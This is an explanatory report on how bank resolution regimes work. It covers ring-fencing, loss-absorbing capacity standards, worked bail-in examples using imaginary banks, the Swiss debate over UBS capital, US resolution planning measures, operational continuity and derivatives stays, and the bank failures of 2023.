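Some banks asked HM Treasury to let ring-fenced banks lend to the rest of their groups without holding capital against the risk. They argued that they had more cash in the ring-fenced bank than they could use, that smaller competitors faced no such limit, and that the trading side would be safer if it could borrow cheaply when markets were volatile. Other banks worried that this would damage depositors' confidence in the ring-fence. The Treasury refused because the two sides would come to depend on each other, making it harder to keep retail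 services running if either failed.

This answer is convincing for the retail bank's depositors, because if the bank could lend freely to the trading side, the money might be gone by the time anyone needed the separation. It is weaker for customers outside the fence. The panel found that the companies there, which also provide critical functions, were more vulnerable to a sudden loss of cash, partly because deposit insurance covered only about 0.4 percent of their deposits.

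Ring-fencing may also trap less money than it appears to. In a resolution, the Bank of England could set aside many of the ring-fencing rules and move spare capital or cash between the retail bank and the rest of the group. The rules would then mainly restrict managers before a failure, when they might be tempted to use the retail bank's money to save the trading business. The drawback is that the rules may block a transfer that would have prevented the failure.

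So far there is little sign that ring-fencing has seriously harmed the economy. The panel found no material effect on the supply or price of loans to British companies, and only limited evidence that ring-fencing had made British banks less competitive. But the panel had only three years of data, from a time when central banks were supplying plenty of cheap money. The funding gap could matter more when funding is tighter.

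Gould objects more broadly that banks that "structure themselves to fail" may serve their customers less efficiently. The small firm that lost its savings account is an example, though the total running cost appears modest, judging by the British figures.

The panel doubted the long-term value of the ring-fence for a different reason. It expected separating companies in advance to stop being useful once banks had shown they could plan and carry out a restructuring quickly after a failure. In 2024, however, three of the eight largest British banks still had weaknesses in restructuring, and the results of the first practical tests are not due until June 2027. It therefore seems too early to rely on plans for a quick split instead of actual separation, at least for retail deposits.

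## Capital and liquidity placed in advance

Even a subsidiary that officials could easily detach from its group needs money to survive the separation. Losses may have used up its capital, so it no longer meets the conditions of its licence. Depositors and trading partners may also be withdrawing cash faster than it can raise more. These problems need different remedies, because a bail-in restores capital without bringing in cash.

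### How much loss-absorbing capacity a bank must hold

Two main standards cover the capital and debt that can bear losses in a resolution. The standard for total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC), which the FSB published in 2015, applies to the banks most important to the global financial system. The EU and Britain also set a minimum requirement for own funds and eligible liabilities (MREL), which covers many smaller banks too. Debt generally counts only if it is unsecured and has at least a year left to run. Deposits that customers can withdraw at any time don't count, because they would be gone before the authority could use them.

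The TLAC minimum is the larger of two amounts:

- 18% × risk-weighted assets
- 6.75% × leverage exposure

To calculate risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk. A safe £100 mortgage might count as £20, and a £100 loan to a company as the full £100. Leverage exposure is roughly everything the bank has lent or invested, with no adjustment for risk. A bank with risk-weighted assets of £400 billion and a leverage exposure of £1,000 billion needs £72 billion, the larger of 18% of the first figure and 6.75% of the second. If its leverage exposure were £1,200 billion, the second amount would be larger and it would need £81 billion. Banks must also hold capital buffers on top of the risk-weighted minimum, and can't count the same capital towards both.

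The EU's basic formula for MREL has three parts:

MREL = loss absorption + recapitalisation + market confidence

The loss-absorption amount is the bank's minimum capital requirement, which is 8% of risk-weighted assets plus whatever its supervisor has added. The recapitalisation amount is normally about the same, because a bank that has lost its capital must replace it to keep operating. The last part is an extra margin, based on the bank's capital buffers, to persuade customers and lenders to stay. If the supervisor has added 2% and the margin is 3%, the requirement is 10% + 10% + 3%, or 23% of risk-weighted assets. A parallel requirement is based on leverage exposure, with a basic 3% for losses and 3% for recapitalisation.

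The Single Resolution Board's latest targets average 23.9% of risk-weighted assets, before buffers, for the euro area's seven globally important banks. The average target is 23.3% for banks with a bail-in strategy. It is lower, at 19.3%, for banks that the Board plans to transfer to a buyer, because a buyer can bring its own capital. On average, the banks under the Board meet about 60% of the target with capital and 40% with debt.

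In Britain, a bank with a bail-in strategy must normally hold twice its minimum capital requirement, and a globally important bank must also meet the TLAC standard. The United States applies TLAC to its largest banks and sets a separate minimum for long-term debt, so that they can't meet the whole TLAC requirement with shareholders' money.

Shareholders' money would absorb losses without any conversion, but banks consider it more expensive than debt. Bail-in debt has also affected how much capital authorities demand. Smith notes that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, cites credible resolution arrangements as a reason for lowering its benchmark for banks' capital. If a bail-in failed, that decision would look less prudent.

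### A £50 billion loss

Tarn, an imaginary British banking group, has £400 billion of risk-weighted assets, £60 billion of equity (shareholders' money) and £56 billion of bail-in debt. After it loses £50 billion, officials decide it needs equity of 14% of risk-weighted assets, or £56 billion, to keep its licence and regain its customers' confidence.

| £ billion | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
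|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Equity | 60 | 10 | 56 |
| Equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 15% | 2.5% | 14% |
| Bail-in debt | 56 | 56 | 10 |

The Bank of England converts £46 billion of the debt into shares, leaving £10 billion unconverted. Tarn could have lost up to £60 billion and still reached 14%. If it had lost £70 billion, converting all the debt would have brought equity to only £46 billion, or 11.5%.

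This example leaves out how risk-weighted assets would change after the loss, perhaps falling as Tarn wrote off loans or rising as the remaining loans became riskier. It also assumes that all the debt belongs to one class, that English courts would uphold its conversion, and that there is no tax or restructuring bill. Most importantly, it assumes that officials know the loss exactly. In a real bail-in they would have only an estimate, and might convert extra debt in case the loss turned out to be larger.

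After the bail-in, Tarn also has less protection against another failure. Its equity and remaining debt total £66 billion, or 16.5% of risk-weighted assets, which is below the TLAC minimum of 18%. It would have to sell new bail-in bonds to investors who had just seen the Bank of England turn most of the old ones into shares.

### The same loss in a foreign subsidiary

Under a single point of entry, Tarn's holding company sells the bail-in bonds and lends the proceeds to its subsidiaries, so that the subsidiaries' losses can pass up to the outside bondholders. A subsidiary's internal loss-absorbing capacity consists of these loans and its equity. If each subsidiary sold bail-in bonds to outsiders instead, several authorities might have to carry out separate bail-ins on the same weekend, and the group could end up with different owners in different countries.

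The arrangement works only if the internal debt is in the subsidiary that makes the loss. Suppose Tarn consists of a bank in Britain and a bank in Canada, each with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets and £30 billion of equity, and all of the £50 billion loss falls on the Canadian bank. The table compares what happens if the holding company has lent the Canadian bank £48 billion of the £56 billion with what happens if it has lent it only £28 billion.

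| Canadian bank, £ billion | Enough internal debt | Too little internal debt |
|---|---|---|
| Equity before the loss | 30 | 30 |
| Internal debt | 48 | 28 |
| Equity after the loss | −20 | −20 |
| Equity after all the internal debt is converted | 28 | 8 |
| Equity needed (14%) | 28 | 28 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 20 |

In both cases the Bank of England converts £46 billion of the outside bonds into shares, leaving the group as a whole with £56 billion of equity. But in the second case, £20 billion of what the Canadian bank needs is in Britain, where the British bank still owes the holding company £28 billion. The British bank could repay £20 billion of that in cash for the holding company to invest in Canada, but it would have to find the cash over a weekend, and its supervisors would have to allow the payment. If they refused, the Canadian authorities would probably take over the Canadian bank,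 and the group would break up even though it had enough loss-absorbing capacity in total.

Although the two banks are the same size, an equal split would leave either one with too little internal debt if it suffered the whole loss. Putting £48 billion in Canada would leave only £8 billion for Britain, and a £50 billion loss there would leave the British bank £40 billion short. To be safe in both places, Tarn would need £48 billion of internal debt in each, or £96 billion in total.

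### Fixed in subsidiaries or held centrally

Alternatively, the holding company could keep the money from its bonds in cash and safe securities, and send £48 billion to whichever bank needed it. This requires far less debt than covering both banks separately. The main drawback is that the Canadian authorities have to rely on a promise of help. The holding company may have spent the reserve by the time the Canadian bank needs it, or the British authorities may want to keep it in Britain. If the Canadian authorities doubt that help will come, they may stop the Canadian bank from sending money abroad at the first sign of trouble, which makes it harder to save the rest of the group. The reserve also earns less than the interest on the bonds that paid for it.

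Under the FSB's standard, an important foreign subsidiary should have internal loss-absorbing capacity of 75% to 90% of what it would need if it were resolved on its own. The group can use the rest wherever losses occur. The range is a compromise, because a higher percentage makes the host country less reliant on the parent but leaves the group less flexibility.

Britain uses a similar percentage, called a scalar, within its own banking groups. The Bank of England plans to review the scalar for ring-fenced banks in the second half of 2026, according to Smith's letter to finance chiefs, and may ask whether the group's other resources are "readily deployable". It is right to check this, because a lower scalar is safe only if the group can move the money. In the euro area, 89% of the Single Resolution Board's resolution plans use a single point of entry, so most groups have to pass losses up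 within the group. The Board sets 82 external targets for groups and 128 internal targets for individual companies.

### Switzerland's dispute with UBS

The Swiss debate is about how a parent bank funds its shares in foreign subsidiaries. According to UBS's figures in WealthBriefing (2026), current law requires UBS AG, the group's main bank, to back about 45% of the value of those shares with Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) and another 17% with Additional Tier 1 bonds. CET1 is the strongest kind of capital and is mostly shareholders' money.

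Suppose UBS AG owns shares worth $100 in a foreign subsidiary and holds $45 of CET1 against them. If the shares lose $60 of their value, UBS AG loses $60 of CET1, but the CET1 it has to hold against the shares falls by only $27, which is 45% of $60. The other $33 comes out of capital that was supposed to protect the parent's remaining business, including its business in Switzerland. In general:

Gap at the parent = loss on the shares × (1 − share backed by CET1)

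Selling a subsidiary below its recorded value has the same effect on the parent as a loss, so a parent in trouble may be unable to afford to sell the subsidiary a buyer wants. This is a problem for separability as well as capital.

In September 2025, after the collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023, the Swiss government opened a consultation on requiring parent banks to back their foreign subsidiaries fully with capital (Federal Council, 2025). It argued that under the existing partial backing, a fall in the value of foreign subsidiaries weakens the parent's capital. According to WealthBriefing, the requirement would start at 65% and rise by five percentage points a year to 100%. The extra capital would be at the Swiss parent, so the proposal differs from requiring more internal loss-absorbing debt in the subsidiaries.

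Parliament has considered weaker versions. The table gives UBS's own estimates of the cost, which it has an interest in presenting as high.

| Version | Backing for the shares | CET1 gap after a $60 loss on $100 of shares | Extra capital at UBS AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | 45% CET1, 17% Additional Tier 1 | $33 | None |
| Upper-house committee | 50% CET1, up to 50% Additional Tier 1 | $30 | About $13 billion, which could be Additional Tier 1 |
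| Upper house | 90% CET1 | $6 | About $16 billion of CET1 |
| Government | 100% CET1 | $0 | About $20 billion of CET1 |

On 23 September 2026 the upper house, the Council of States, voted 29 to 16 for the 90% version, which a strong minority of its committee had proposed (trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026)). Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate votes for 90% CET1 capital backing for UBS* (2026) describes the rules as tough, although they are slightly milder than the government's. The $16 billion estimate comes from EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). On 24 November the economic committee of the lower house, the National Council, also supported 90%, according to the news site finews's *Lex UBS* (2026). The full lower house had not yet voted.

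UBS (2026) argues that full backing would over-insure against an unrealistic scenario and that its capital, cash and bail-in debt already protect taxpayers. It cites independent analyses suggesting that the authorities could have resolved Credit Suisse under the existing rules. UBS also regards its international business as a source of stable earnings, which would mean that the business helps protect the Swiss parent as well as exposing it to risk.

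UBS is probably right that its foreign subsidiaries are unlikely to lose all their value at once, but the government's case doesn't depend on a total loss. With 45% backing, a 20% fall leaves a gap of $11 for every $100 of shares. UBS has a better point about bail-in debt, since bondholders could cover such a gap in a resolution, though that is less useful to a bank trying to avoid resolution by selling a subsidiary. Additional Tier 1 bonds have a similar limitation, because they usually absorb losses only when the bank's capital falls below a set level or the authorities decide that it can't survive. The committee's version would be cheaper for UBS, but it would do much less to help the parent sell a subsidiary at a loss while still trying to recover.

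### Cash after the bail-in

Tarn's bail-in has restored its equity to £56 billion, but customers may take a while to believe that the bank is safe. Suppose they withdraw £60 billion in the first week and Tarn has £45 billion of cash and securities it can sell immediately. It needs to borrow the other £15 billion, and the lender will want collateral worth more than that. Converting the Canadian bank's internal debt repairs its capital but provides no cash, because the bank lent the money to its customers years ago.

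By the resolution weekend, a bank may already have used much of its best collateral. Smith expects British banks to assume in the current assessment, whichever scenario they choose, that they have already borrowed from central banks and taken other costly emergency measures by then.

Cash also has to be in the right company and currency. Spare pounds in London won't repay a Canadian depositor on Monday unless Tarn can exchange them and its supervisors allow the transfer. The Single Resolution Board's 2025 liquidity exercise tracked subsidiaries and currencies separately, and some banks had to supply part of the data more than once a day. Tracking cash this way can help managers find a shortage in Canada on Friday and act before Monday, although it doesn't give the bank more cash.

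### The four American measures

In the United States, a group's subsidiaries have to survive while its parent goes through bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC therefore expect the eight largest US banks to use four measures to estimate how much capital and cash each material entity will need.

| Measure | Full name | What the bank estimates |
|---|---|---|
| RCAP | Resolution capital adequacy and positioning | How much loss-absorbing capacity the group needs, and how to divide it between the subsidiaries and the parent before a failure |
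| RLAP | Resolution liquidity adequacy and positioning | How much cash and easily sold assets each subsidiary needs for at least 30 days of stress, and whether the subsidiary or the parent should hold them |
| RCEN | Resolution capital execution need | How much capital each subsidiary needs after the parent files for bankruptcy, until it is stable, sold or closed |
| RLEN | Resolution liquidity execution need | How much cash each subsidiary needs over the same period |

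Resolution capital adequacy and positioning (RCAP) and resolution liquidity adequacy and positioning (RLAP) cover the capital and liquidity that a bank puts in place in advance. Under RLAP, the bank can't assume that one subsidiary's spare cash will cover a shortage in another, because a foreign authority might block the transfer. Resolution capital execution need (RCEN) and resolution liquidity execution need (RLEN) are estimates of how much capital and liquidity the bank would use up in carrying out its resolution plan.

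To estimate RLEN, a bank adds the cash a subsidiary needs for its daily operations to the largest total outflow it expects after the filing. Harlan, an imaginary American group, has a brokerage in London that needs at least $4 billion on hand to make payments during the day. Harlan forecasts these cash flows after its parent's bankruptcy:

| Day after the filing | Net cash flow, $ billion | Running total, $ billion |
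|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | −4 | −9 |
| 3 | −3 | −12 |
| 4 | +2 | −10 |
| 5 | +4 | −6 |

The brokerage needs $12 billion for the worst point and $4 billion for daily operations, or $16 billion in total. A forecast based only on the end of the week would give $10 billion, and with that amount the brokerage would fail on the third day. Harlan estimates RCEN similarly, from the losses it expects as the brokerage sells assets and closes contracts.

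### When the parent has to file

Harlan's parent has to file for bankruptcy while the group still has enough capital and cash for its subsidiaries. The bank compares the group's capital and cash with its estimates of RCEN and RLEN, and sets triggers that require managers or directors to act before either falls short. In this example, cash runs short before capital does.

| Day | Available cash, $ billion | RLEN for the group, $ billion | Margin, $ billion |
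|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 62 | 40 | 22 |
| Tuesday | 55 | 42 | 13 |
| Wednesday | 48 | 45 | 3 |
| Thursday | 41 | 46 | −5 |

The estimated need rises during the week because markets are getting worse and trading partners are likely to demand more collateral. On Tuesday the margin falls to $15 billion, the first trigger Harlan has set, and the parent has to hand over most of its remaining cash for the subsidiaries. On Wednesday it falls to the second trigger, $5 billion, and the directors meet to decide whether to file for bankruptcy. If they wait until Thursday in the hope of finding a buyer, the subsidiaries will be $5 billion short when the parent's bankruptcy begins.

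The triggers are meant to prevent the kind of delay that occurred at Lehman. They also give directors a difficult choice, because filing for bankruptcy ends any chance that the parent might recover.

### Secured support agreements

A holding company close to bankruptcy may have good reasons not to send its last cash to its subsidiaries. Its bondholders could object that the money belonged to them, and a bankruptcy court might later reverse the transfer. Directors who fear a lawsuit could hesitate when the London brokerage needs the money.

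Large US banks try to prevent this with secured support agreements, which the parent signs long before any crisis. A typical agreement works like this:

1. While Harlan is healthy, its parent transfers much of its spare cash and securities to a separate funding company within the group. This company has few or no outside creditors who could compete for the money.
2. The parent keeps enough to pay its own debts and expenses, and promises to hand over most of the rest if the group reaches a trigger.
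3. The parent pledges assets as security for that promise, so the subsidiaries have a stronger claim to them than the parent's ordinary creditors do.
4. After the trigger, the funding company has to send capital or cash to the subsidiaries that need it.

In Harlan's case, the parent transfers its cash to the funding company on Tuesday and files for bankruptcy on Wednesday. The funding company can then send the London brokerage its $16 billion without waiting for the judge. The agreement also reduces some of the doubts about holding resources centrally, because a foreign authority can rely on a secured contract instead of a promise of help. This support is still less certain than cash already in the subsidiary, and no court appears to have decided whether such an agreement would survive a challenge by a large bank's bondholders.

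### How much the estimates depend on assumptions

To estimate RLEN, Harlan has to guess how fast customers will leave, how much collateral trading partners will demand, what its assets will sell for and which foreign authorities will let cash move. The estimate is sensitive to these guesses. If the London brokerage's outflows on the first three days were 50% higher, it would need $22 billion instead of $16 billion.

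Gould would prefer to abolish all four measures. In his statement on the 2026 feedback letters, he describes the requirements as costly and complicated. He also calls the models behind the measures "highly assumptions-driven" and would re-examine the triggers that depend on those models.

The best reply is that a bank would need these assumptions even without the measures. Harlan's directors would still have to decide when to file and how much to send to London, and without a model they would be guessing with less information. A model also lets officials change an assumption and see how the result changes, which is how they found the weakness in Citigroup's forecasting tools. If the agencies had never asked for an estimate, that weakness might have stayed hidden until a crisis.

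That is a good argument for making the estimates, but a weaker one for attaching binding triggers to a single figure. Harlan could instead calculate RLEN under several sets of assumptions, and its directors could start preparing to file when the most pessimistic estimate left no margin. The first transfer of cash is harder to make flexible, since a promise that the parent could easily withdraw would be worth little to its subsidiaries. If Harlan's forecast is too pessimistic, the parent may have to hand over its cash during a crisis it could have survived, and then be unable to pay its own bondholders.

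## Changes that keep services and contracts running

A subsidiary with plenty of capital and cash can still stop working if another company controls something it needs. Calder's retail bank, for example, doesn't process its own payments.

| What a payment needs | Who controls it | How it could stop after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 operations staff | The New York trading company | The company enters bankruptcy and stops paying them |
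| Payment software | An outside supplier, which licenses it to the holding company | The supplier cancels the licence when the holding company enters resolution |
| Customer data | The group's computer company | The company runs out of cash and closes its data centre |
| Access to dollar payments | Another bank, which sends them for Calder | The other bank decides that Calder is too risky |

Any of these could leave customers of a solvent bank unable to pay their rent. Preparing for this is called operational continuity. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets the rules. They cover critical services, those a bank needs to perform its critical functions or run its main businesses.

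### Reorganising one payment service

Calder begins by mapping the service. The PRA expects a bank to keep a record of which functions each critical service supports, who provides it and from which country, what it costs, which contracts govern it, and who owns the equipment, software and data. The bank has to update this record at least once a year and be able to search it quickly, because officials may need it over a weekend. While mapping, Calder finds a dependency that nobody had listed, a fraud-checking program in Dublin that must approve every payment before it leaves the bank.

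Calder then decides who should own the service. The PRA allows a bank to run a service itself, buy it from another company in the group or an outside supplier, or combine these. If the retail bank owned the payment system, it would keep the system in a sale, but the rest of the group might lose it. An outside supplier wouldn't fail along with Calder, but Calder would have less control over it. The group chooses its computer company because it could serve every part of Calder during a break-up. It then moves the staff, the software licence and the fraud program to that company.

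If a bank can't show that it would keep access to assets held elsewhere in the group, the PRA may expect the company that uses the service to own or lease those assets itself. A separate service company should employ the people who run the service and pay most of their salaries. It shouldn't depend on executives with major responsibilities elsewhere in the group, who might have other priorities during a resolution.

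The next step is to rewrite the contracts. Under a PRA rule, a supplier must not have the right to end, suspend or materially change a critical service because the bank or another company in its group is in financial trouble or in resolution. The bank must be able to keep the service for as long as it pays. The PRA's current rules, *Operational Continuity*, also require a predictable pricing method and prices that unrelated companies might agree on. Calder's computer company used to receive a lump sum from the group's budget. It now charges a fixed fee plus a price per payment, so a buyer could see what the service would cost.

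The computer company also needs money of its own. The PRA expects a service company within a group to have access to cash or easily sold assets worth at least one-sixth of the annual fixed costs of the critical services it provides to the bank. If those costs are £360 million a year, it needs £60 million, which covers them for two months if the retail bank pays nothing. If the bank pays half its bill, the monthly shortfall is £15 million and the money lasts four months. If the company also has to spend £5 million a month on bonuses to stop staff leaving, the money lasts three months.

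The company may spend this reserve only on keeping services going in a resolution, and the group can't count the same assets towards its ordinary liquidity requirements. If the minimum reserve doesn't cover the risks the bank has identified, the bank has to arrange more. In 2024 the Bank of England found that some of the largest banks had considered only one kind of problem at a time, although a late payment and many resignations could easily happen in the same week.

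Finally, Calder prepares for a buyer. Suppose it sells its card business after the bail-in, and the buyer needs 18 months to move the customers to its own computers. Until then, Calder's computer company keeps processing the cards under a transitional service agreement. The agreement lists the services, their price and quality, the date they end, and who may see which data.

Calder can't write this agreement in advance because the terms depend on what it sells, but it can keep the necessary information ready. It also needs the right terms in its existing contracts. If the software licence covers only companies in the Calder group, the computer company might breach it by processing cards for the buyer. The PRA therefore expects contracts to let a business keep using a service for a reasonable time after leaving the group. In the Bank of England's current tests, banks have one week to produce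 a transitional agreement, and Smith also asks them to list their sources and say who approved the agreement.

### Suppliers that refuse

The PRA's contract rules bind the bank, but an outside supplier can refuse the new terms they require. In 2024 the Bank of England reported that the eight largest British banks had generally made progress in adding these terms, but that suppliers of critical services had refused them in a minority of cases.

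Barclays still had some service contracts without the required terms. The Bank of England graded this as an area for further enhancement, which is milder than a shortcoming. It didn't publish the number of contracts, the services involved or a deadline, and said only that it would keep engaging with Barclays on the issue. The Bank expected all eight banks to treat such findings as a priority and show improvement by the start of the third assessment. They had to put the terms into every new or renegotiated contract and consider a specific plan for each remaining one. Barclays had no such finding in 2022, but its contracts may not have got worse since then, because officials first applied a revised PRA policy in 2024.

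Outsiders could learn little about the danger from the number of missing terms. A bank could fix 99 of its 100 contracts and still be unable to send payments if the last one covered its payment software. But a supplier that expects to be paid has little reason to abandon a large customer. It is more likely to demand payment in advance or a higher price, and the required terms help protect against a sudden price rise as well as a cancellation.

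### Derivatives and the right to leave

Derivatives need special rules because the law often lets trading partners end them as soon as a company fails. When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, most of its creditors must stop collecting debts and seizing assets, but its derivatives trading partners are largely exempt. Lehman's trading partners relied on this exemption.

A contract may also contain a cross-default clause, which lets one side end it when another company in the other side's group fails. Calder Swaps, which now holds Calder's interest-rate swaps, could lose its hedges because its holding company had entered resolution, even if Calder Swaps itself was solvent and up to date with its payments. If its partners ended the hedges on Monday morning and interest rates rose by half a point before it could replace them, it would lose £100 million on its customers' contracts.

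Resolution laws prevent this with stays, which suspend or remove the right to end a contract. In Britain, a resolution doesn't itself count as a default as long as the bank keeps meeting its main obligations under the contract. The Bank of England can also suspend termination rights until midnight at the end of the next business day. If it announces the suspension on Sunday evening, Calder's partners can't terminate before Tuesday.

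When the FDIC takes over an American bank, the bank's trading partners generally have to wait until 5 p.m. on the next business day before they can end their contracts because of the failure. If the FDIC transfers the contracts to a buyer or a bridge bank before then, the partners can no longer end them for that reason. The FDIC has to transfer all of a partner's contracts or none of them, so it can't keep the profitable ones and abandon the rest.

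A stay doesn't excuse a missed payment. If Calder Swaps can't deliver the collateral it owes on Monday, its partners may eventually end their contracts for that reason, so the stay is of little use without the cash discussed in the previous section.

### The protocol for foreign contracts

A New York court might not apply a British stay to a contract under New York law. To address this, 18 large banks agreed in 2014 to the Resolution Stay Protocol, drawn up by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body. Under the protocol, each signatory accepts the stays in the other's home country as part of their contract. Signing once changes a firm's contracts with all the other signatories, so it doesn't have to renegotiate thousands of them. A 2015 version added securities lending and similar contracts.

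The protocol also covers American bankruptcy, where the law provides no equivalent stay. This matters for groups like Harlan, the imaginary American bank, whose parent would file for bankruptcy while its London brokerage kept trading. The protocol limits the right of the brokerage's trading partners to end their contracts because the parent has filed. If the parent had guaranteed those contracts, the parent would have about two days to move the guarantee to a new company or get it high priority in the bankruptcy.

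An investment fund has little reason to give up a right that protects its clients, and the protocol binds only those who sign it. Regulators therefore made accepting stays a condition of trading. British rules bar banks from entering many foreign-law contracts unless the other party accepts the British stays, and American regulators adopted similar rules for the most important banks in 2017. This was more effective than asking each bank to negotiate, because a fund that refused one large bank would face the same demand from the next.

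In 2024 the Bank of England found no material issues with how the eight banks had prepared their financial contracts, although it hadn't yet examined this area in detail. The current assessment includes a review of the risk that contracts will still end early. No large bank's failure appears to have tested the protocol in court.

### Access to payment and settlement systems

Even with its staff, software and contracts in place, Calder can't pay anyone unless it can use the systems that connect banks. Payment systems move money between banks, and settlement systems exchange securities for money. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays one side if the other fails. Together, these are called financial market infrastructure.

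No bank can guarantee its own access, because the operator also has to protect the other members. If a clearing house let Calder keep trading without enough collateral, the other members might have to cover Calder's losses. Resolution alone isn't normally a valid reason to expel Calder, but the operator can still enforce its other rules. The Bank of England's temporary suspension of termination rights doesn't apply to clearing houses or the main payment and settlement systems.

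An operator may also ask for more protection without expelling anyone. A clearing house that normally holds £2 billion of Calder's collateral might demand £3 billion by noon on Monday. Calder would keep its access only if it could find another £1 billion that morning. The bank that sends Calder's dollar payments could stop giving it credit during the day and insist on receiving the money before sending each payment.

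Calder can prepare by listing its connections, reading each operator's rules on troubled members, estimating the extra collateral and arranging a backup. HSBC's incomplete list was one of its shortcomings in 2022. The backup has to be ready before Calder fails, because another bank would need time to check Calder's finances and connect the two banks' computers.

The Bank of England's 2019 policy on access to market infrastructure explains how it expects to use its section 3A power to order banks to remove obstacles to that access. The Bank could order Calder to prepare a backup, but it can't use that power to order an American clearing house to keep Calder as a member. Continued access therefore depends partly on agreements between authorities and operators that Calder can't arrange itself.

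### What the FDIC wants to know

The FDIC's June 2026 proposal would require large American banks to supply more operational information but less analysis. For each important computer system, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison of the current and proposed rules, *Redline current regulation 360.10 and resolution planning rule text*, a bank would have to identify the owner, any licensor, the staff who run it, the businesses that use it, its location and the related contracts. The bank would also have to list its payment and settlement providers, with the value and volume of business that goes through each.

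Daily cut-off times also matter because if a bank fails at 6 p.m. but processes transfers until 9 p.m., deposits could keep leaving for three hours. Many banks also run sweeps, which automatically move customers' money between deposits and other accounts or investments at the end of the day. A sweep that ran after the failure could change who appeared to have an insured deposit, so the FDIC would ask what controls the bank has for stopping sweeps immediately.

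According to Cleary Gottlieb, links between failed banks' derivatives and those of their subsidiaries complicated some of the FDIC's decisions in the 2023 failures. The proposal therefore also covers subsidiaries' derivatives.

The FDIC also wants to give buyers better data. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Hill (2025) says potential buyers told the FDIC that it was hard to bid at short notice. They wanted complete, well-organised online data rooms with up-to-date figures on the failed bank's cash. Buyers who can't see what they are getting offer less, and the deposit insurance fund bears the cost. Speed matters because Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank continued to lose deposits after the FDIC moved them into bridge banks.

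According to PwC's *Our Take*, the proposed discount would cut a large bank's insurance premium by 0.5 basis points if the bank passes data-room tests, and by another 0.5 if it gives the FDIC access to its suppliers or internal systems. A basis point is one-hundredth of a percentage point. If a bank pays premiums on $200 billion, each reduction would save it $10 million a year.

The data-room tests are probably more useful than another list in a submission that banks update every three years. Hill argued similarly in 2023 that a list of key employees in a plan was less valuable than the ability to produce an accurate one when the bank failed. The proposed rule would still require the list, but it would no longer expect tests and would rely on the optional discount to encourage them.

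The difference from the British rules is clearest for suppliers' contracts. An American bank would have to identify any contract for a critical service that appeared to let the supplier leave or change the terms when the bank failed. It would no longer have to discuss, as it does now, how to reduce the risk of interruption. A British bank has to get such rights removed from its contracts, or at least try to.

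### Dependencies that remain

Some requirements remove a dependency, while others only remove a company's right to exploit it or make sure that officials know about it.

| Dependency | What changes in advance | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and software in an affiliate that might fail | Calder moves them to a company with its own funding | Dependence on the new company |
| An outside supplier | The contract bars it from leaving because of the resolution | Calder still needs the supplier and has to pay it |
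| Derivatives partners | Laws and the protocol limit their right to leave | They can leave if Calder misses payments |
| Payment and settlement systems | Calder prepares collateral, information and a backup | Each operator still decides whether Calder meets its rules |
| An American bank's reliance on its affiliates, under the FDIC proposal | The bank describes it | The whole dependency |

The contract terms also don't help when a supplier wants to keep working but can't. The International Association of Deposit Insurers' *10th Americas Deposit Insurance Forum* (2026) describes a study by two Federal Reserve economists of a cyberattack on a technology company that processed payments for many banks. The attack forced the company offline for several days. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers in one morning, and some financial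 institutions needed a week to return to normal. None of them failed, but a bank going through a resolution at the time would have had no service, however good its contract was.

The PRA expects banks to set charges that would let another provider readily take over a critical service. Even with such charges, Calder couldn't move millions of daily payments to another processor over a weekend unless it had already built and tested the connection.

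## What the bank failures of 2023 showed about the plans

In less than eight weeks in the spring of 2023, three large American banks failed, the Bank of England sold the British subsidiary of one of them, and the Swiss authorities arranged the takeover of Credit Suisse, one of the banks most important to the global financial system. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), these events were the first real test on a larger scale of the standard the Board adopted in 2011. The table compares the preparations with what happened in four of these cases, using officials' estimates from 2023.

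| | Preparations | What the authorities did | Public support and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | First resolution plan, which the FDIC was still reviewing | Began a payout, switched to a bridge bank, sold it after 16 days | Protection of all deposits, at an extra cost of $14.2 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK | Strategy of insolvency | Sold the bank to HSBC over a weekend | The American parent lost its shares and capital instruments |
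| First Republic | Third resolution plan, which the FDIC was still reviewing | Sold the bank to JPMorgan Chase | $13 billion loss for the deposit insurance fund |
| Credit Suisse | Bail-in with a single point of entry | Arranged a merger with UBS | Large public credit lines and a state guarantee; holders of Additional Tier 1 bonds lost about 16 billion Swiss francs |

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors, many of whom kept far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered. The bank held a lot of bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning.

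California's banking regulator closed SVB on Friday 10 March. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a temporary bank and told uninsured depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. Over the weekend, officials saw customers of other banks starting to move their deposits. On Sunday the government invoked the systemic risk exception, which frees the FDIC from its duty to choose the method that costs the insurance fund least. The FDIC then protected every deposit and moved the business into a bridge bank. On 26 March it sold the deposits and loans to First Citizens Bank and agreed to share the losses on some of the loans. SVB's shareholders lost their investment. Other banks must pay a special charge to cover the $14.2 billion cost of protecting the uninsured deposits.

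SVB had filed its first resolution plan in December 2022. The FDIC takes about four months to review such a plan, so it hadn't finished when the bank failed. According to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), the plan didn't list potential buyers for the whole bank or explain how much cash the bank would need and where it could get it. Gould guesses that neither SVB nor the FDIC had planned for a payout on Friday followed by the systemic risk exception on Sunday. That seems likely, because officials changed course out of fear for other banks.

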